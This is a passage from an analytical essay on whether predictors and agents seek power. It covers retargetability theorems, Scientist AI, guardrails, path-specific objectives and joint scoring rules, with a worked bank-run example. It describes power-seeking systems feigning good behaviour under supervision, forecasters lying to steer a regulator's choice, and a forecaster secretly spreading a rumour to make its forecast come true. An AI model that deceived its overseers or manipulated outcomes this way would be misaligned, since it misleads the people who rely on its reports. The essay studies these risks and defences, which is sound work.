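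Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. An agent can be more likely to choose one action than another and still be unlikely to choose it. People asked for a number between one and a billion may favour 500,000,000 over 456,034, but few will pick either. Eliminating humanity might also leave an agent with fewer choices, since people's behaviour creates many of the decisions it faces. Gallow's results are compatible with the theorems, and he disagrees mainly about how much follows from them.

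### Systems that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops Turner's earlier assumption of optimality. It considers any procedure whose choice depends on an adjustable parameter, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable if changing the parameter can move its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. A retargetable procedure chooses from the larger set for most settings of the parameter.

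One of the paper's examples is a procedure with no goal. It takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise, so it chooses B for five of the six settings. A procedure that always chooses A is not retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it. The refitted bank forecaster resembles this second procedure in one respect, because its forecast depends only on past outcomes and would be the same whether its publisher wanted more readers or fewer.

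Retargetability addresses the objection that real systems are not optimal, but the conclusion still concerns most settings of a parameter, and developers use only one. Turner himself has also argued that trained policies do not optimise their reward. *The Veto Variable* cites this as a reason for caution in applying the theorems to trained systems. It limits its claim to settings where researchers have proofs or measurements, such as optimal policies, trained goals under certain assumptions and small simulated grids. It concludes that whether the most advanced AI systems internally represent shutdown as a disadvantage is an open empirical question.

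Conversations with a model can't settle that question. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. The model refused and explained why this would be wrong. Thorstad takes this as evidence that language models understand instructions too well to pursue a badly worded goal regardless of the harm. The exchange shows that the model could recognise the problem, but it is weak evidence about how a system would act if it had the means. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a power-seeking system would behave as its supervisors wished as long as it expected them to penalise anything else. If so, a power-seeking system would presumably give the same answer as GPT-4o.

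## Is a predictor with great capacity and no objective over outcomes dangerous?

Such a predictor can be dangerous, but it lacks several things that make an agent of the same capacity dangerous. Suppose two forecasters can each start a bank run by printing a high number. One wants the bank to fail, and the other reports whatever its data support. The first will look for the forecast that frightens the most depositors. If the editor prints a note about deposit insurance beside the forecast, it will look for wording that still alarms them. The second has no reason to work around the note, so making depositors less susceptible can reduce the risk. In the earlier example, halving their susceptibility cut the probability of a run under refitting from 0.75 to 0.25. The second forecaster also gains nothing from having more readers next month, so it has no reason to seek power.

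The predictor's influence isn't aimed at any particular outcome, which is reassuring if the harm is hard to cause by accident. Farquhar and colleagues compare some systems to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. A bank with nervous depositors is more fragile, because a single high estimate of its chance of failing may be enough to make it fail.

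### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose building powerful AI systems that predict without pursuing goals. They argue that humans are likely to lose control of a system only if it has three properties: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. By this definition, an ordinary classifier that learns to report accurate probabilities has no goal, but it has a preference if its developers give one class twice the weight of another.

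The proposed system, Scientist AI, would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could act only by reporting probabilities. Its world model generates theories about what caused the data, and its inference machine weighs those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The system keeps no memory between questions, which makes it hard for it to pursue a plan across them.

Training such a system on human writing is risky, because people write to persuade, flatter and deceive, and a program that imitates them may pick up their goals. Scientist AI would therefore record a sentence from a website as "this author wrote X" and treat "X is true" as a separate hypothesis. A user could then ask whether X is true instead of what somebody would say.

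*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a requirement, consequence-invariant training, that developers not reward, rank or select versions of the predictor based on what happens after people use them. This rules out the newspaper chain's practice of copying its best-scoring forecaster. Outcomes that follow release can still enter the data for a later training run as ordinary observations.

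The 2026 paper also proves a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

Pr(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

A predictor is dangerous here if using it, even behind a safety filter, would raise the risk of some specified harm above a chosen threshold. To find R, group all possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most by which training could multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. (These numbers are invented.)

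Bengio and colleagues argue separately that R and C are small, because the proof doesn't establish that either is. They expect R to be small because serious harm would require the predictor to make many coordinated errors, each underestimating the danger, and few possible predictors do this. They expect C to be small because training never rewards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by coincidence.

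This argument is strongest for harms that, like a long conspiracy, require many coordinated steps. It explicitly concerns harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, so it doesn't cover a bank run started by one forecast. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the combined effects of several predictors.

### What Scientist AI would publish

Suppose someone asks Scientist AI how likely a bank run is. As before, a published forecast p makes the probability 0.15 + 0.8p. The 2025 proposal is to ask about a world in which the answer has no effect, for instance because somebody deletes it immediately. The answer would then be 0.15, the same as the answer from the forecaster scored only on withheld forecasts. The imagined world must be possible, because the probability of an event given an impossible premise is undefined. Any number would then be as correct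 as any other, which would make hidden influence possible.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because anyone reading it knows that nobody deleted it. If the newspaper prints 0.15, the probability of a run becomes 0.27.

Bengio and colleagues' later design avoids this by treating publication as an intervention. The predictor estimates what would happen after each possible forecast is published. A separate program, the scaffold, then chooses which forecast to publish, using written criteria that people can inspect. If the criterion is that the forecast must be accurate once published, the scaffold publishes 0.75. If no such forecast exists, it can publish the one that differs least from the predictor's estimate of what would follow.

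### Harm without a target

A predictor can do great harm without having an objective over outcomes, and the harm grows with the number of people who rely on it. Refitting made a bank run five times as likely even though no forecaster had that objective, and the hypothetical cancer model led to 20 deaths even though it matched its records exactly. A more accurate predictor could have more influence because people would trust it more.

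The best reply is that this kind of harm is comparatively easy to correct, because the predictor doesn't conceal it or resist being switched off, and can even help to prevent it. In the 2026 design, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability q of a specified harm, both if the scaffold publishes the forecast and if it publishes nothing. It compares the two estimates using log-odds, the logarithm of q/(1 − q). Without a forecast, the log-odds of a bank run are −1.73. Publishing a forecast of 0.75 raises them by 2.83, and publishing 0.15 raises them by 0.74, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 would block the first forecast and allow the second.

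But the guardrail checks only for harms that someone has specified. It would have protected the cancer patients only if the hospital had thought to ask about the effect of withdrawing treatment. Depositors who know about the guardrail may also take a missing forecast as bad news, so withholding it could also do harm.

### Several forecasts that would all come true

If more than one forecast would be accurate once published, accuracy alone does not determine which one a predictor should publish. Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer, and their confidence affects how much money she gets. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate once published, so a predictor that picks one helps decide the company's future.

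An honest predictor might accidentally pick a forecast that leads to a bad outcome, but a predictor that developers selected for how accurate its forecasts are once published would systematically favour forecasts that make the outcome more certain. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) cites an extreme version of this worry from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023), that a dead human is more predictable than a live one.

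One reply is to let people choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues' scaffold would do this by applying written criteria, including safety. The predictor no longer chooses, but whoever writes the criteria then has an objective over outcomes. That may be desirable, since most people would want the criteria to favour a bank's survival. They may find it harder to agree about the startup if its success would ruin a competitor.

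Heitzig's reply is to publish a set of probabilities according to a fixed rule, so that nobody chooses between them. Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the predictor publishes the set C. The rule reports the smallest set that satisfies

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Readers may narrow the published set C to any smaller set C′ and act on that. The equation requires C to contain exactly the probabilities that these readings lead to. C′ can be empty, which represents giving no answer, so C always includes the probability that holds without a forecast. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest solution exists.

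If the answer must be an interval and readers react more strongly to higher probabilities, the interval runs from the probability without a forecast to the forecast that repeated questioning would settle on. For the bank, it runs from 0.15 to 0.75. If the startup's probability of success without a forecast is 0.05, its interval runs only from 0.05 to 0.1 and leaves out the self-fulfilling forecast of 0.9. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, which would extend the startup's interval to 0.9.

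Heitzig's rule removes the predictor's discretion but deliberately keeps its influence, since people consult a predictor in order to act on its predictions. The rule requires the predictor to know how people would react to every set it could report. And a founder who learns that her chance of success is between 5% and 90% may reasonably feel she has learned very little.

### An owner with a goal

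The predictor's owner can supply the goal the predictor lacks. Suppose the newspaper's owner has bet on the bank's shares falling. The owner asks the predictor how many of the 1,000 depositors would withdraw after each of the five possible forecasts, and it answers accurately for all five. A forecast of 80% would lead to 220 withdrawals, compared with 20 for today's forecast of 5%, so the owner prints 80% to push the shares down.

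Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that people could use Scientist AI to design biological weapons or write tailored propaganda. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent with a certain goal would do next, having a program carry out each answer, and adding the results to the next question. The whole system would then search for effective actions and adapt when they failed, even though the predictor itself had not changed.

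A second copy of the predictor could screen questions and answers for danger, but an owner who wants to cause harm could remove the screen. The 2025 paper concedes that technical measures are not enough and calls for laws, regulation and international treaties. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly treats Scientist AI as one component that needs independent verification and operational controls. In the predictor's defence, any powerful tool can be misused, whereas a system with its own goals could also work against a well-meaning owner.

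### Reducing the capacity

Designers and regulators can make a predictor safer by reducing its capacity to influence outcomes or by removing its incentive to do so. Hardt and colleagues prove a bound on performative power, P ≤ 2LΔγ, that shows how the first approach might work. Giving users better alternatives lowers the bound by reducing Δγ, the amount they would lose by going elsewhere.

Suppose a high ranking on a video site is worth £100 to a video maker, and the best alternative is worth £70. If the investigator measures each change to a video by what the change costs, L is 1 and the site's power is at most £60 per video maker. If the alternative improves to £90, the limit falls to £20. A better alternative lowers the limit without any action by the site, so it does this whatever the site's objective is.

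The bound assumes that nobody spends more on changes than they gain, but video makers who misunderstand the ranking could do so. The model also fits panicking depositors poorly.

Competition can even reduce a firm's power to zero. In Hardt and colleagues' model, two firms offer identical services, and each accepts everyone whose score is above a threshold. If the firms are lenders, each gains from every borrower who repays and loses the same amount on every one who doesn't. Applicants go to the lender with the lower threshold, choose at random if the thresholds are equal, and improve their scores if a loan is worth the effort.

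Suppose that 60 is the lowest threshold at which a lender doesn't lose money. If both lenders required 65, either could attract all the applicants by requiring 64, so competition drives both down to 60. If one lender then raised its threshold, every applicant would go to the other and still aim for 60. Lowering the threshold would change how people behave, but the model excludes this because the lender would lose money. Each lender therefore has a performative power of zero.

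The result depends heavily on these assumptions. A lender with enough savings to accept losses for a year could lower its threshold and would have power again. Applicants can also be under pressure when power is zero, since they may all be spending a great deal to reach 60 and neither lender can change this alone.

Firms can regain power by acting together. In Hardt and colleagues' market of identical firms that share the population equally, each of a hundred firms has a hundredth of a monopolist's power, but together they have all of it if they collude. In the bank example, measured from a forecast of 0, each of a hundred newspapers would have a power of 0.008, and a cartel of all hundred would have 0.80. Hardt and colleagues mention common ownership by large investors as one reason firms might collude. Newspapers that bought their forecasts from the same AI company could have much the same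 effect without any agreement.

### Removing the incentive with a path-specific objective

A path-specific objective gives an action no credit for its effects through a delicate variable. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into a river.

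An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. The agent with the path-specific objective treats the person as still on the path when it evaluates its actions, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short way. In another test, an agent that acted at random 10% of the time sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then deliberately used the clear path.

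They then applied the method to Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, in which a selection step favoured recommenders that changed users' interests. The new selection step scored each recommender as if users' preferences had stayed the same or developed naturally. This slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' remedy, reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate and increased the drift.

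Preferences still drifted under the path-specific objective, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics more often. Removing the incentive may therefore not be enough to protect users.

In the bank example, suppose the run is the delicate variable and printing 0 is the default. The path-specific objective then scores every forecast as if the probability of a run were 0.15, so it leads to the same forecast and side effect as scoring only withheld forecasts.

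### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson removes the incentive in another way, by making forecasters compete. A decision-maker asks them what would happen after each possible action, chooses an action, and scores only the forecasts for that action. Because each forecast assumes a particular action, it can't change that action's outcome by influencing what the decision-maker does, but it can influence which action the decision-maker chooses.

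Suppose a regulator has two plans for rescuing a bank. Plan A works half the time and plan B a quarter of the time. A forecaster is scored by the logarithmic rule. If it is honest, the regulator chooses A and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that A works only 20% of the time, the regulator chooses B and the expected score rises to −0.56, because the result of B is easier to predict. The lie goes undetected because the regulator never tries plan A. The numbers come from an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. They proved in 2010 that if the decision-maker always takes the best-looking action, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem for a single forecaster.

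Hudson solves this by using at least two forecasters and giving each one its own score minus the average score of the others. If the regulator chooses the more predictable plan, every forecaster's own score improves equally, so the gains cancel. The regulator also considers only the most favourable forecast for each plan. If one forecaster is honest and the other claims that A works 20% of the time, the regulator chooses A, and the dishonest forecaster scores 0.22 less than the honest one. If both lie, either could gain 0.22 by telling the truth about A.

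Hudson proves that under these rules honesty is an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and receives honest forecasts about it. The proof has three steps:

1. In any equilibrium, every forecaster expects a total score of zero. The scores add up to zero, and any forecaster can avoid a loss by copying its rivals.
2. Suppose that a false forecast made some action look better than the best action really is. Another forecaster could be honest about that action without changing the decision, and would expect a positive score. This contradicts step 1.
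3. Suppose that a forecaster made the best action look worse than it is. A rival could report it honestly, get it chosen and expect a positive score, which is again a contradiction.

Another theorem shows that only zero-sum scoring of this kind can give such a guarantee when the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike, so developers are unlikely to arrive at it by accident. The forecasts for actions that the decision-maker rejects may still be wrong, although Hudson shows that a decision-maker who chooses partly at random can create an incentive for honest forecasts about some of those actions too.

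The decision-maker must describe the actions in enough detail. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecaster can still influence which meal the diner orders. Hudson proves that the number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of actions, so a decision-maker could search a long list by repeatedly dividing it in half.

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to influence the choice of action. They predicted the results of the chosen actions well, but their forecasts across all the actions became less accurate. The decision-maker also did worse with them than with competing models. In a second experiment, Hudson competitively trained models that had already learned to manipulate, using two slightly different predictions from the same model. This reduced the manipulation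 faster and further than removing the reward for it. The simulation was artificial, so the method still needs testing with real decisions.

The main theorem assumes that all the forecasters have the same information. Suppose that one of the regulator's two forecasters has no information and gives every plan a 50% chance of working, and that the regulator averages the two forecasts. The uninformed forecaster's expected score is −0.69 whatever the regulator does, so subtracting it no longer cancels the gain from an easier prediction. The informed forecaster can again claim that A works 20% of the time, get the regulator to choose B, and expect to outscore its rival by 0.13.

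Competition can also make matters worse if forecasters can do more than forecast. Suppose they would all honestly give a bank run a probability of 0.15. One of them secretly spreads a rumour that raises the probability to 0.95, then forecasts 0.95. Its expected squared error is 0.64 lower than its rivals'. The scoring rule cancels changes that help every forecaster equally, but this change helps only the forecaster who knows about it. Joint scoring is therefore suited to systems whose only action is to report a prediction.

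### Both approaches applied to the bank

The table below compares these approaches using the bank example. With several newspapers, the probability of a run depends on their average forecast. The last column gives that probability if one newspaper's owner wants a run and prints 1, while any others print their usual forecast.

| Arrangement | Usual forecast | Probability of a run | With one hostile owner |
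|---|---|---|---|
| One newspaper, scored on the published outcome | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One newspaper, path-specific objective | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Two newspapers, scored against each other | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| A hundred newspapers, each scored on the published outcome | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| One newspaper, scored on the published outcome, with susceptibility cut to 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

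Scoring the two newspapers against each other stops them from exaggerating, because each does best by printing 0.75 whatever the other prints. If they were scored separately, they could settle on both printing 1. But even when they are scored against each other, the bank still fails three times in four, because printing a forecast of 0.75 causes it to fail at that rate. The path-specific objective leaves a much smaller side effect, but it does not restrain an owner who ignores the forecaster and prints 1.

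Having a hundred newspapers almost eliminates the influence of any one owner, but it leaves their combined influence on depositors in place.

Only reducing susceptibility limits both accidental and deliberate harm, and it works by making readers less attentive to the forecast. Depositors and regulators would also be less attentive to a warning they could use to save the bank.
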